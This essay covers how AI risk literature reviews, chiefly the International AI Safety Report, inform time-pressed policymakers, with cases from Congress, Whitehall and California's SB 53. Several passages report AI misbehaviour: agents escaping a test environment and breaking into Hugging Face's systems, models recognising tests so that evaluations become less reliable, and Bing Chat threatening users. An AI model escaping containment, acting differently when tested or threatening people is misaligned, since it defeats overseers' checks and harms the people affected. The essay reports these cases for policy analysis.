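# How Technical AI Risk Research Reaches Policy Decisions Made Under Time Pressure

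## How officials decide and how little time they have

Governments draw on technical research when they decide how to handle the risks of advanced AI, such as models that can break into computer networks or escape their developers' control. Much of this research reaches them as literature reviews, which summarise the published work on a question. In spring 2026 James Newport, a former UK Treasury official who directs the Swift Centre for Applied Forecasting, argued that such reviews rarely influence the officials who advise on a decision. He wrote that a policy official may have 15 minutes to read a brief and 48 hours to make a recommendation. A brief here means a document, usually one to four pages long, for someone who must decide or advise.

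The 15-minute and 48-hour figures come from Newport's experience, not from measurement. The post containing them was published on 29 April 2026 under the name JamesN, and it also announced the results of a competition in writing the forecast-led advice that Newport prefers. Newport has therefore done the official's job but now has a stake in the answer. Other evidence mostly supports the 15 minutes. The evidence on the 48 hours is more mixed, because some officials work on a piece of advice for months and others must finish it the same day.

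### The eight stages of a decision

Newport splits a government decision into eight stages. The first is *identification*, when somebody notices a problem. Campaigners, researchers and companies then give the problem *oxygen* through long reports, press releases and round tables. Officials, the civil servants and agency employees who advise leaders, begin *monitoring* it and discuss whether to take it further. If they do, the next stage is *escalation*, when they write to a senior leader about it. The leader replies with a *steer*, telling them to ignore the problem, keep watching it or bring options. Officials then give *advice* by writing up the options with a recommendation, and the leader makes the *decision*. In *implementation*, officials draft a law, build a business case or open a consultation.

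A US Senate bill on AI literacy went through most of this chain. Wagstaff, who advised Senator Mark Kelly on AI in 2023 and 2024, recounts its history in *What I Learned Serving as an AI Fellow in the U.S. Congress* (2026). The problem was that people believed things chatbots had made up. In Wagstaff's main example, lawyers cited court cases that did not exist, and by early 2026 one public database listed 891 legal decisions that mentioned trouble with generative AI. Newspapers drew attention to the problem. Wagstaff did the monitoring in Kelly's office, meeting constituents, companies and agencies and helping to build a list of ideas for AI bills. The list went up to Kelly (escalation), who came back with comments and priorities (the steer). A team then developed the literacy idea and presented its advice as a draft bill. It would direct the Secretary of Commerce to write a national strategy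 and run a public campaign. Kelly, a Democrat, and the Republican Mike Rounds introduced it on 30 July 2024.

From here the case follows Newport's chain less closely, because a senator who agrees must still ask the rest of Congress, while a minister's agreement usually settles the matter. A companion bill followed in the House that September, and in May 2025 the measure returned in the next Congress, merged with another bill on AI education. Wagstaff's account, from February 2026, records no vote on it, so the eighth stage, the campaign itself, had not begun. The bill was introduced eleven months after Wagstaff flew to Washington, even though it proposed public education and had a sponsor from each party. A decision can take years even when the people involved have only minutes for each document.

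Newport thinks most AI safety writing enters at the identification and oxygen stages, but offers no count of papers by stage. Newport grants that some such work has to come first so that anyone will listen, but objects that each time an idea passes from one stage to another, the next person can misread it or give it lower priority. Government departments are also short of staff and driven by crises. Newport therefore recommends going straight to the advice stage, or even to implementation, with a finished options paper or a drafted law. The literacy bill fits this reasoning fairly well, since the specialist who helped turn a worry into a bill worked in the office of its future sponsor. An outsider who arrives with a draft before anyone has given a steer is in a weaker position, because no one has asked for options yet.

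Policy work is also less orderly than this chain. The Institute for Government (2022), a London think tank, cautions that policy making is "messy" and has no single right answer, and that much of the skill lies in building consensus. Sometimes the stages happen in reverse, as in *Rapid policy making* (Dzimwasha, Davison and Hodgkin, 2025), which describes officials who had to construct a policy after a minister had unexpectedly announced it. Months later, one of them was still working out what it would look like. The Institute for Government (2025) mapped fast policy work from the officials' side and included steps that Newport leaves out, among them internal clearance, sign-off by other departments and a round of revision. A recommendation can fail at any of these steps, where it is read by people its author did not have in mind.

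### Who reads what, and for how long

UK officials put options and a recommendation to a minister in a formal brief called a submission. The Institute for Government's *Handling submissions as a special adviser* describes how it reaches the minister. Officials draft it, often over weeks or months. The minister's private office, a small team of civil servants, sorts it by urgency. A special adviser, who is a political appointee, comments on it, and it goes into the minister's "box" with everything else that needs an answer. One former adviser recalled receiving 30 to 50 submissions a day. Another spoke of about 80 decisions a night and of learning to "pattern match", or guess the minister's answer from the answer to something similar three months earlier.

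Spending 15 minutes on each of 30 to 50 submissions would take between seven and a half and twelve and a half hours, so an adviser with that load cannot give all of them the time Newport describes. A minister with 80 decisions in an evening has far less time for each. These are two people's memories, presumably of busy posts, but they suggest that Newport's figure is generous for the top of a department. Ministers also differ in what they want to read. *Ministers reflect on the civil service* (McAlary and Bryer, 2026), which draws on the Institute's archive of interviews with nearly 200 ministers, recounts that Philip Hammond, chancellor from 2016 to 2019, asked Treasury officials to send him short "paragraphs" on minor updates twice a day, and that the Treasury made the format routine.

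If anyone in government reads a long technical paper, it is more likely to be one of the officials who draft the submission. Dzimwasha and colleagues surveyed 135 policy civil servants and interviewed 32 people from the civil service and research institutes about urgent work that falls short of a true emergency. This work ranged from same-day submissions for a ministerial announcement to multi-year strategies squeezed into a few months. A 48-hour deadline is well within that range, and may be quite common, though the study does not establish how common. In Civil Service World's *The rise of rapid policymaking demands a shift in capability*, a former official reports having to do some rapid work in every policy role of the previous decade, outside any actual crisis.

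When officials are short of time, their use of evidence suffers. Officials told Dzimwasha and colleagues about superficial analysis, rushed decisions and a failure to learn from earlier attempts. One had worked on compensation for victims of infected blood and called the consultation "pretty meaningless", because the team had no time to engage with the responses. Another had to plan for cuts to legal aid without a chance to argue that the total would be counterproductive. A shorter brief might have helped the first official, but it would have done little for the second, who already had an argument and was not allowed to make it. According to the Institute for Government, departments in a hurry may also rely on expert networks and standing advisory groups. This favours researchers whom officials already know.

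Not all of Whitehall is overwhelmed. In the Cabinet Office's *Civil Service People Survey 2025* (2026), which drew 343,961 responses, 64% of civil servants called their workload acceptable, according to *One-in-three civil servants moan of being overworked* (Partridge, 2026). At the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which leads on AI policy, 70% of the answers on resources and workload were positive. That ties it with the Ministry of Defence for the lowest score among 19 main organisations, but the benchmark that the Welsh Government published alongside its own results was only 75%. Newport describes a shortage of time for a given document on a given day, which an annual survey of staff morale is poorly suited to detect.

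Legislators have much less staff support. A UK member of parliament typically has three to five staffers, many of them busy mainly with constituents' problems, according to García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, an account of meetings held for the campaign group ControlAI between late 2024 and May 2025. Members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures usually have two to four, and some members of the House of Lords have none. In an office of four, the person who reads a brief on AI probably also handles unrelated issues such as housing. García Martínez estimated that 80 to 85% of the parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly through occasional use of a chatbot, though this is one campaigner's estimate and covers only people who had agreed to a meeting.

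Congressional offices in the United States face the same competition for attention. Constituents ask them for help with federal agencies. In an informal 2024 survey cited by Roll Call (2026), House offices reported averages of 10 to 51 new cases a week and Senate offices 40 to 325. The number of core entry-level posts in the House fell from about 1,883 in 2016 to 1,574 in 2025, according to First Branch Forecast's *When Interns Become Infrastructure*. The *Congressional Capacity Brief* reports that most staffers who manage policy portfolios have only one or two years of experience in Congress. During weeks in Washington, members spent about 35% of their working time on legislation and policy of every kind, according to older figures from BenefitsPRO (2013).

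*State of the Congress 2024* (Goldschmidt, 2024) reports a Congressional Management Foundation survey of senior congressional staff, conducted in late 2023, in which 81% of those with an opinion felt overwhelmed by the demands of the job. Only 138 people replied, about 5% of those invited. Unhappy staffers may have been keener to answer, or the busiest may have had no time to, and the survey data don't show which. In an earlier survey by the same foundation, 24% were satisfied that members had adequate time and resources to understand and deliberate policy, and 62% were dissatisfied, according to results published by Brookings.

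Congress employs people to digest technical material. The Belfer Center found through interviews and a survey that committee staff often evaluate it, and that the Congressional Research Service, an in-house research agency, compiles studies quickly on request. According to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, Congress also had the Office of Technology Assessment from 1972 until the 1990s, which wrote some 750 reports at the request of committee heads, and company briefings now fill part of the gap it left. A think-tank economist quoted there repeatedly hears from staffers that their boss wants to do something on AI but has given no further direction. In June 2026, two House members released a draft framework of nearly 270 pages for governing the most advanced models.

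None of these figures measures how long anyone spends reading research. The closest evidence is an old study from another field, health policy. Between November 2000 and January 2001, researchers interviewed 292 US state officials about the studies they received. *State Officials Often Do Not Read Health Policy Research, Study Says* (KFF Health News, 2002) reported that the officials, on average, estimated they skimmed 53% of this material, never read 35% and read 27% in detail. (The shares add up to more than 100% because the officials estimated each one separately.) They also considered 49% of it irrelevant to their current work, so lack of time was only part of the problem, and shortening the irrelevant studies would not have helped.

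### Policy windows and the uses of research

How relevant research is to a policy decision depends heavily on timing. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon described three largely separate streams in government: problems that people want solved, proposals that specialists have been working on, and politics, such as elections and the public mood. A policy window is a short period when the three come together and change becomes possible. A disaster, a new government, or a scheduled event such as a budget can open one. It closes when attention moves elsewhere or people feel they have dealt with the problem. Specialists usually need longer to develop a proposal than the window lasts, so the proposals that get through tend to be ones that were already prepared.

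Congress's rush for AI expertise in 2023, after ChatGPT made the subject famous, looks like such a window. Wagstaff, one of six fellows in a "Rapid Response AI Cohort", interviewed with a panel on 15 August that year, received a job offer on the 18th and flew to Washington on the 30th. An open window improves a prepared proposal's chances but doesn't guarantee its success. By Wagstaff's tally, the Congress of 2023 and 2024 passed no regulation of AI, although it did pass laws to use AI in airports and navy shipyards.

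Research can also matter without leading to a new law. Writers usually credit Carol Weiss, a sociologist who studied how governments use social science, with distinguishing three kinds of use, although her own list in a 1979 article had seven. *Instrumental use* means that research settles a choice, as when a ministry drops a plan to buy an AI model because a test showed that the model leaks confidential data. *Conceptual use* means that research changes how people think about a problem, perhaps years before any decision. *Symbolic use* means that people cite research to justify a choice already made.

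These uses are hard to tell apart from the outside. At the Munich Security Conference in 2025, Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, cited the International AI Safety Report, a large review of the evidence, when warning that danger could come from AI models themselves as well as from people who misuse them. The citation was conceptual use if the report had changed Kyle's mind, and symbolic use if a speechwriter had added it to support a line the department already held. García Martínez recommends pointing to official statements like this one when briefing lawmakers about loss of control, which gives the report a second use whether the first was conceptual or symbolic.

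The official Newport describes, who has 15 minutes and a recommendation to write, needs research for instrumental use, and Newport finds that reviews serve this use poorly. Conceptual use has no such deadline. The Doris Duke Foundation's guide lists two more kinds of use, which depend even less on a persuasive document. Process use occurs when taking part in a study changes how policymakers think and act, and imposed use occurs when a law or contract obliges them to consult research. The guide also describes a board whose members, when told that "the research says X", almost never asked which research or how it was done.

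## What literature reviews of AI risk do well and where they fall short

The best-known literature review of AI risk is the International AI Safety Report. It began at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where 30 countries agreed to support a shared account of what scientists know about the most advanced models. As host, the UK commissioned Université de Montréal computer scientist and Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio to lead the work, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). The secretariat came from Britain's AI Safety Institute, a state body that tests models and is now called the AI Security Institute. When an interim version came out in May 2024, a journalist at The Logic called it "the world's highest-stakes literature review" in *Bengio's landmark report clocks pace of AI advances, potential risks*.

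Two full editions have followed. The first, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), came out in January 2025 and was credited to 96 experts. The second (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) came out in February 2026, written by over 30 people with guidance from more than 100 experts. Outside specialists read early drafts of the second edition, and a combined draft then went to senior researchers, companies, campaign groups and a panel of experts nominated by more than 30 governments and international organisations. The writers kept full control of the content. The whole process took a year, starting with planning in February 2025.

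Neither edition recommends any policy. Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official who advised on both, defended this rule at a panel discussion in February 2026 (transcribed in Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level*, 2026). Nelson argued that countries have different concerns, so telling them what to do with the evidence is outside the mandate. The rule presumably also makes it easier for experts from China, Ukraine and Saudi Arabia to advise on the same text. Even with this rule, the United States, which had a member on the first edition's panel, is not among the countries listed in the second.

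Bengio and colleagues want to help policymakers with what they call the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities improve quickly, but evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. If governments act too early, they may lock in measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, which the United Nations released in July 2026, describes the same problem and warns that it may be too late to act once the evidence is clear.

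The second edition is easier for a busy reader to use than the first. The executive summary shrank from ten pages to three, and the main text now ends near page 147 instead of page 215, partly because it no longer covers bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. The new edition also adds forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute, scenarios from the OECD, and a single page on what has changed since the first edition. An official with 15 minutes could read the new summary, but the whole text would take almost five hours at two minutes a page.

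### Why a review may fail to move a decision

Newport's complaint about reviews combines several different faults. A review may be too long or arrive too late. It may offer no options, leave out the legal and political obstacles to acting, or give no probabilities. Each fault has a different remedy, and the evidence that each one matters varies in strength.

Much of that evidence consists of officials and researchers describing their frustrations. *Strategies for effective dissemination of research to United States policymakers* (Ashcraft, Quinn and Brownson, 2020) reviewed studies that had systematically examined how research on social policy reached US policymakers, and excluded those that only asked policymakers what they liked. After screening 5,225 titles and abstracts and 303 full papers, the review included 27 studies. It concluded that research spreads best when researchers start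 early, find champions inside government, know the people and the process, allow for local circumstances, and make the work timely, relevant and accessible. But only six of the 27 studies were purely quantitative, and the review warns that rigorous evaluation is rare. Its conclusions describe patterns across interviews and case studies, so they can't show how much difference a shorter or earlier document would make.

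The best-supported faults in that review are lateness and ignorance of the process. Timing also appears in the earlier international research that Ashcraft and colleagues summarise, along with personal relationships and the availability of resources. The evidence that length is a fault is weaker, because "accessible" could mean short, free of jargon or easy to find, and literature reviews were themselves among the ways research reached policymakers. In one of the 27 studies, which drew on 49 interviews and more than 300 survey responses, leaders of state education agencies named research syntheses among their sources.

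Relevance, which the review also found to matter, depends on what the reader is dealing with that month. Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development, told the same February 2026 panel that nearly every policymaker Teo met was upset about harmful AI-generated images because constituents complained about them. Teo warned that these colleagues would lose interest if discussion of AI safety felt too theoretical. Singapore had already passed a law requiring online services to remove such images once notified. A review that gives loss of control and image abuse a chapter each may be well balanced, but Teo's colleagues would still have to find the eight pages they need.

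Legal obstacles are a particular problem for an international review because they differ between countries. A British official who reads that testing before release has become less reliable, and wants to require more of it, needs to know whether the government can compel a company to hand over an unreleased model. It can't, according to *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. The AI Security Institute depends on companies' voluntary cooperation. A review for 30 governments could not reasonably include this kind of legal detail for each of them, so someone in each country has to write it.

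Bengio has conceded that something is missing between the science and the decision. At the February panel he proposed adding "scientifically grounded policy options". Scientists, economists and other researchers would set out what a government could reasonably do, including nothing, and what the evidence suggests each choice would lead to, without picking one. This would meet much of Newport's objection while keeping the rule against recommendations. Nelson pointed out that the second edition already ends its sections with some brief references to policy. A sister document, the Singapore Consensus on research priorities (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), goes a little further and sorts its findings under headings such as cyber misuse and child safety. Each section opens with what is at stake, but the rest is mostly research to fund, with little on what a minister could order.

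Probabilities are missing because of how the writers understand rigour. Bengio told the panel that scientists whose work policymakers will use should claim only things "they're totally sure about". That protects the writers from embarrassment, but it excludes many of the judgements an official has to make. In the 2026 executive summary, for example, Bengio and colleagues write that by 2030 progress could plausibly slow or plateau, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically. They give no odds there, though a department would prepare very differently for slower progress than for dramatic acceleration.

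There is some evidence that politicians want forecasts, but it is thin. On the day the second edition came out, the Conservative peer Lord Markham asked in the House of Lords whether Britain's "best minds" were preparing a forecast of an AI-driven economy, according to Hansard (2026), the official record of Parliament. Lord Leong, answering for the government, talked about spending and skills. Ashcraft and colleagues do not list probabilities among the things that help research reach policymakers, and their work supports this complaint about reviews less than it supports the other four.

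### How quickly a yearly review goes out of date

The first edition of the International AI Safety Report was out of date before it was published. Writing ended on 5 December 2024, and the UK government published the report on 29 January 2025. In those 55 days, OpenAI announced test results for a new model, o3, which did far better than any earlier model on several hard tests of programming and reasoning. Yoshua Bengio, the report's chair, had until recently believed such a score on one of these tests was out of reach. He added a note at the front asking readers to keep in mind that AI had gained capabilities since the risk assessments were written.

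Measurements by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, show how large this problem has become. METR estimates the length of the tasks, mostly in software, that a model can complete half of the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. In November 2026 it reported, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. If that pace holds, the best models will handle tasks about ten times as long when the next yearly edition appears.

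The same formula gives the error for any delay. The length grows by about 21% in one month, triples in six and reaches 5.7 times its starting value in nine. At today's pace, it would grow by a factor of 1.4 in the 55 days between the end of writing and publication. Progress was somewhat slower while the second edition was being prepared. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl cited a study in which the length rose from about 40 minutes to over two hours between January and August 2025. At that rate, it doubled about every 4.4 months, or grew six- to sevenfold in a year, which was already too fast for an annual publication.

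In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a programmer about half an hour. By November, METR was measuring up to 27 hours for publicly available models. The two figures are not directly comparable, because METR's is for tasks that models complete half of the time, and METR used new, harder tasks. But an official who used the February figure in a November submission would still have badly misled the minister.

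A tenfold increase in the length of tasks AI models can complete doesn't mean a tenfold increase in danger. Much of a review also stays useful after its test scores are out of date. The explanation of why models that can recognise a test are harder to evaluate is as useful now as it was in February, and so is the distinction between misuse, malfunction and wider social disruption. Trends also stay accurate for longer than individual measurements, so a reader who knows the date of a measurement and the rate of growth can make a rough correction. This is a reason for reviewers to print both next to every capability figure.

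Bengio's team responded to the problem by publishing shorter Key Updates between editions. Two appeared in the autumn of 2025, the first on capabilities and their implications for risk. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) covers safeguards and opens with a single page of highlights. One highlight, which an official could copy straight into a brief, is that skilled attackers could still get past models' safeguards about half of the time when given ten attempts. In a statement carried by AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, Bengio said the aim was to give decision-makers "timely updates". The UN panel similarly plans to publish thematic briefs between its annual reports. On METR's numbers, task length would still triple between six-monthly updates, although that is much better than a factor of ten.

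### What health policy does about slow reviews

Health researchers faced the problem of slow reviews long before AI researchers did, and one of their solutions was the *rapid review*. In a full systematic review, researchers try to find every relevant study on a question, often with two people checking each other's judgements, and the work can easily take a year or more. A rapid review keeps the defined question and the documented search but cuts some other steps, so it takes weeks or sometimes days.

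Ashcraft and colleagues' review shows why a thorough search takes so long. They searched five databases for studies from 1980 to 2019 and added 137 publications that experts had recommended. One author screened every title and abstract, and a second checked a random fifth. Both read the 303 full papers, settled disagreements by discussion, and separately extracted data from each of the final 27. Someone who needed an answer in three weeks might search two databases, begin in 2005 and have one person extract the data. These shortcuts make it more likely that a reviewer will miss or misread a study, so careful reviewers state which steps they left out.

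Two of the 27 studies are about organisations that produce evidence for legislators. In the California Health Benefits Review Program, university faculty and staff summarise the literature on the medical effectiveness and cost of treatments for the state legislature. The other was a "rapid response" network for the US Congress. Its organisers trained 22 specialists in prevention and 10 congressional offices, and the specialists then answered the offices' questions in person or by video. The search for evidence started from the legislator's question, which removes the risk of an irrelevant review. Field trials would have to test whether such services change what legislators do.

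Rapid reviews may suit AI even better than they suit medicine. The length of tasks AI can complete grows by about a fifth during a month-long review and by a factor of ten during a year-long one, so a faster review improves accuracy more than it would in a field that changes slowly. However, medicine has large databases and an accepted ranking of study designs, while much of the important evidence on AI appears in company reports and on the websites of testing organisations, which a quick search of journals would miss.

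Britain's parliament already has something close to a rapid review of AI risk. In October 2026 the House of Commons Library, which does research for members of parliament, published Rough (2026), *AI safety*. It explains the main risks, the state of the law and incidents from that summer, including one in which agents running on an OpenAI model escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a machine learning company. It shares the International AI Safety Report's aim of informing readers without telling them what to do, but differs from that report in being written for one legislature and only a few months behind events.

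### From the California report to SB 53

The best example of an AI risk review followed by a law comes from California. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have made companies liable if their AI models caused serious harm. Technology companies had fought it hard, according to the United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency*. Newsom objected that the bill covered only the most advanced models and so could give the public "a false sense of security". The same month he asked three senior academics and policy experts to prepare a report on how the state should govern AI. They released a draft on 18 March 2025 and the final version on 17 June. On 29 September Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act.

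Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) say in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that they argue neither for nor against any particular bill, but their work was otherwise much closer to a policy decision than that of Bengio's team. They wrote for one government, which had asked for their advice, and kept to 53 pages. They drew on technical research and the history of the internet, consumer products and energy policy to develop eight principles that lawmakers could use. Several of these principles have clear counterparts in SB 53, as described by the California Governor's Office in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) and by Law Commentary in *California Enacts AI Safety Disclosure Law Targeting "Frontier" Model Developers*.

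| Principle in the report | Provision in SB 53 | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Protect whistleblowers | Protection for people who disclose significant health and safety risks from frontier models | Close |
| Set up a system for reporting harmful events | Developers report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Close |
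| Publish more about safety and give outside testers legal protection | Large developers summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and describe any outside evaluations | Partial |
| Keep thresholds up to date | A state department recommends updates to the law each year | Partial |
| No counterpart among the eight principles | Civil penalties, and plans for a public computing consortium called CalCompute | None |

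The California Governor's Office says the law "builds on recommendations" in the report. That is useful evidence, but the office had commissioned the report and had good reason to present it as a success. The bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, also introduced SB 53 in February 2025, before even the draft report was public. He had previously written SB 1047, which passed the legislature with broad support. So the report did not put AI safety on California's agenda or persuade the legislature to act, and Wiener would very probably have tried again without it.

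Wiener needed a bill that Newsom would sign. When SB 53 was introduced, he said that he was "closely monitoring" the working group, according to Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law*. Newsom had chosen the group's leaders, so its conclusions gave a fairly good idea of what he could accept. They favoured disclosure and incident reporting, and the law relies on these where SB 1047 had relied on liability. In the *SB 53 Signing Message*, Newsom (2025) emphasised that the state would be better able to monitor critical safety incidents and respond to them. The group's report probably shaped the content of the law and gave Newsom a respectable reason to sign a second bill after vetoing the first. In Weiss's terms, that would be both instrumental and symbolic use.

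The case is evidence against the claim that reviews always fail. It also supports part of Newport's argument, because this review had a client, a deadline set by the legislative calendar and principles that a drafter could turn into clauses. The longer International AI Safety Report also contributed to the review. Rishi Bommasani and colleagues took their definition of artificial general intelligence from that report, Bengio reviewed their draft, and Bommasani had helped write the report's 2025 edition. Few legislators will open the 200-page report, but it may still supply material and expertise for the 53-page review that reaches them.

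### Ministers and the International AI Safety Report

Ministers have endorsed the International AI Safety Report many times. Peter Kyle, who cited it in Munich, and Clara Chappaz, France's AI minister, wrote a joint foreword to the first edition. On publication day Kyle also sent a copy to the chair of the House of Commons science committee, with a letter that his department published (DSIT, 2025). The British minister Kanishka Narayan and India's Ashwini Vaishnaw wrote forewords to the second edition. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources hosts the report on its website and names the Australian on the expert panel. Governments routinely do most of this for documents they have sponsored. Vaishnaw is more specific than the others and singles out "if-then" commitments, in which a company promises particular safeguards if its model reaches a dangerous level of capability.

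The UK government presented the first edition of the International AI Safety Report as preparation for the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. After the summit, Knott, a computer scientist in New Zealand, wrote in the lecture slides *A summary of what's in the 2025 International AI Safety Report* that informing the discussion there "didn't happen". This is one observer's view, and Knott doesn't describe what delegates had read.

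On 3 February 2026, the day the second edition appeared, Lord Tarassenko told the House of Lords that capabilities were improving faster than expected, and called this a key finding of the report. He asked whether the government would set up a group of experts to study where that might lead. Lord Leong did not answer the question or mention the report. He replied that the AI Security Institute had carried out more than 30 tests of advanced models in the previous couple of months, according to Hansard. In December 2025, Narayan had similarly answered a written question about AI systems that escape human control by describing the institute's work on the evidence, as Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) records. British ministers seem to prefer evidence from a body that they fund and can direct. Since the institute also runs the report's secretariat, the report may still influence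 ministers through the institute's staff, but the answers don't show whether it does.

A more concrete proposal than a working group might not have helped Tarassenko. A few minutes later, Viscount Colville asked whether the UK might copy California's law and require developers to publish an assessment of catastrophic risks before they release a model. Lord Leong responded with plans for AI skills training and support for small companies. Colville's proposal got no further than the review had, although oral questions are a poor test because ministers reply in under a minute and avoid announcing policy.

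Britain has had the evidence for some time but has not passed a law on the most advanced models. The governing Labour Party promised "binding regulation" of their developers in its 2024 manifesto, but by October 2026 the government had not introduced legislation to do this, according to Rough. The following month the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in the UK's arrangements and made recommendations on each. Several address the same issues as California's SB 53, including incident reporting and whistleblowers. Ministers could have borrowed that law's text at any time in the previous year, so a lack of detailed options can't be the main reason for the delay.

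### The dispute over standards of evidence

Even an up-to-date review with a full set of options doesn't settle how strong the evidence must be before a government acts on it. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, a 2024 article by Bommasani and 16 co-authors, argues that the risks behind a "highly committal" policy, meaning one that is costly or hard to reverse, should meet a high standard of evidence. An unnecessary restriction does harm, as an unnecessary medical treatment does, and a government that has built an agency around the wrong risk may find it hard to change course. The article proposes four milestones, including research on the *marginal risk* of AI (how much danger it adds to what people can already do without it) and a plan that matches policies to possible future conditions.

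*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) replied that a high standard of evidence can prevent the evidence from being gathered. Companies hold much of the relevant information and choose what to release. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users, and Microsoft never published a report on what had gone wrong. Researchers also study what is easy to measure, so offensive sentences get more attention than slow effects on society. A rare disaster may also have no precedent in the record. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine times without disaster before it exploded in 1986, and that record helped engineers to discount the warnings. A legislature that waits for proof without requiring anyone to produce it may therefore wait indefinitely.

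Their second argument is that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries delayed regulation for years by calling for more research. Casper and colleagues print a statement from each of those debates beside one from a 2024 letter by members of Congress opposing SB 1047, then invite the reader to guess which is which. They also report that five of the 2024 article's 17 authors had ties to AI companies that the article did not specify. The resemblance is uncomfortable, but the state of the evidence differs. By the mid-1960s scientists had strong evidence that smoking causes cancer, and the tobacco industry was denying it. Honest researchers still disagree about how likely the worst risks of AI are, so a call for more evidence about them may be a fair description of the problem rather than a delaying tactic.

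The two camps agree on a good deal in practice. The 2024 article reserved its high standard for highly committal policies and also supported incident reporting and tests by outsiders, although Casper and colleagues object that it gave regulators no definite role in them. A year later, Bommasani and colleagues told California that evidence should include predictions, simulations and adversarial testing as well as harms that have already occurred, and they recommended policies designed to generate more of it. Casper and colleagues list 15 such "evidence-seeking" measures for governments. SB 53 is largely a law of this type, since it mostly requires companies to report and disclose rather than restricting what they may build. Newsom had called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science" when he vetoed SB 1047, and he later signed SB 53, which offered both camps something they could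 support.

The two sides would read the same review differently. Bengio and colleagues found that tests before release have become less reliable because models can more often tell when they are being tested. Someone who applies a high standard of proof may conclude that the danger is unproven and that the government should wait. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell would treat the same gap as grounds for requiring companies to open their models to inspection. Stephen Casper and Rishi Bommasani both helped write the 2025 and 2026 editions, so they can evidently agree on a summary of the science while disagreeing about what a government should do about it.

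Their agreement on disclosure also gives little help to an official considering a much more drastic step, such as stopping the release of a model, a power the House of Commons committee wants the British government to have. Stopping a release by mistake could cost a company a great deal of money, while allowing one by mistake could kill people. How much evidence the official needs depends on the size of those two losses and on how likely the harm is, and a summary of published studies usually doesn't estimate either.

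## Starting from the decision instead of the research

Decision-oriented research is meant to supply the estimates that summaries of published studies usually lack. The researcher starts by identifying the decision-maker, their powers, the deadline, and the options, including doing nothing. The researcher then asks which facts would change the choice and investigates only those.

Suppose an AI company is about to release a model that is very good at breaking into computer networks, and Britain's health secretary has until Friday to decide whether to spend £40 million on an emergency programme to secure hospital computers. A literature review might cover ten years of research on AI and hacking, but the health secretary's choice depends on narrower questions, such as how likely criminals are to use the model for a major attack on hospitals in the next year, how much of the damage the programme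 would prevent, and whether hospitals could install the new software in time. To check whether a question matters to the decision, the researcher can imagine its two most different plausible answers. If the health secretary would do the same thing either way, the question can wait. A study of whether the company should delay its release can also wait, because a health secretary has no power to order that.

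Tom Kalil, who worked in the White House for Presidents Clinton and Obama, used a similar test on visitors. In *The Magic Laptop Thought Experiment*, Kalil recalls that many people came to say their subject was important and deserved more attention, but didn't always have a specific answer when asked what the administration should do. Kalil therefore asked them to imagine 15 minutes in the Oval Office with a president who would call anyone on the planet if the visitor had a good idea. The visitor had to say whom the president should call and what he should ask them to do, and the people called had to be plausibly willing and able to do it. Kalil notes that a company won't act directly against its shareholders' interests. An AI risk researcher whose plan depends on a developer giving up a profitable model therefore needs to find either a law that could compel the developer or a reason for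 it to agree.

Planning backwards from a decision can't uncover a risk that no decision-maker is dealing with yet. The method is for the later stages of Newport's eight-stage chain, when a decision is close.

### When acting is worth the cost

Four numbers give a first answer to whether the health secretary should act. Let *p* be the probability of the harm if the government does nothing, *L* the loss it would cause, *e* the share of that loss the action would avert, and *C* the cost of acting. On average the action saves *p* × *e* × *L*, so it is worth its cost when

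*p* × *e* × *L* > *C*.

Dividing both sides by *e* × *L* gives the action threshold, the probability of harm above which acting is worthwhile:

*p* > *C* / (*e* × *L*).

In the invented case, *C* is £40 million. Suppose a major attack would cost £2 billion and the programme would avert a quarter of that, or £500 million. The threshold is then 40/500, or 8%.

This saves a good deal of research. If one expert puts the chance of an attack at 15% and another at 60%, they disagree strongly about the risk, but both estimates lead to the same decision about the programme, so the official doesn't need to settle their argument by Friday. A disagreement between 5% and 12% is much smaller but matters more because it could change the decision.

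The formula can also show that *p* is the wrong thing to study. If engineers disagree about whether the programme would avert 5% or 50% of the loss, the threshold could be anywhere from 40% down to 4%. An afternoon with someone who has secured a hospital network might help narrow that range. A capability evaluation would not help much, because it tests what the model can do.

### Acting now or waiting for better evidence

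Officials can often also commission a study and decide later. Suppose a study would cost nothing and show for certain whether the attack was coming, but by the time it finished, the programme could avert only £250 million of the loss instead of £500 million.

If the health secretary waits, there is a probability *p* that the study finds an attack is coming. The government then spends £40 million to save £250 million, a net gain of £210 million. If the study finds no attack is coming, the government spends nothing. In millions of pounds, waiting is therefore worth 210*p* and acting now is worth 500*p* − 40. The two are equal when 290*p* = 40, so when *p* is about 14%.

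| Chance of an attack | Average gain from acting now | Average gain from waiting | Better choice |
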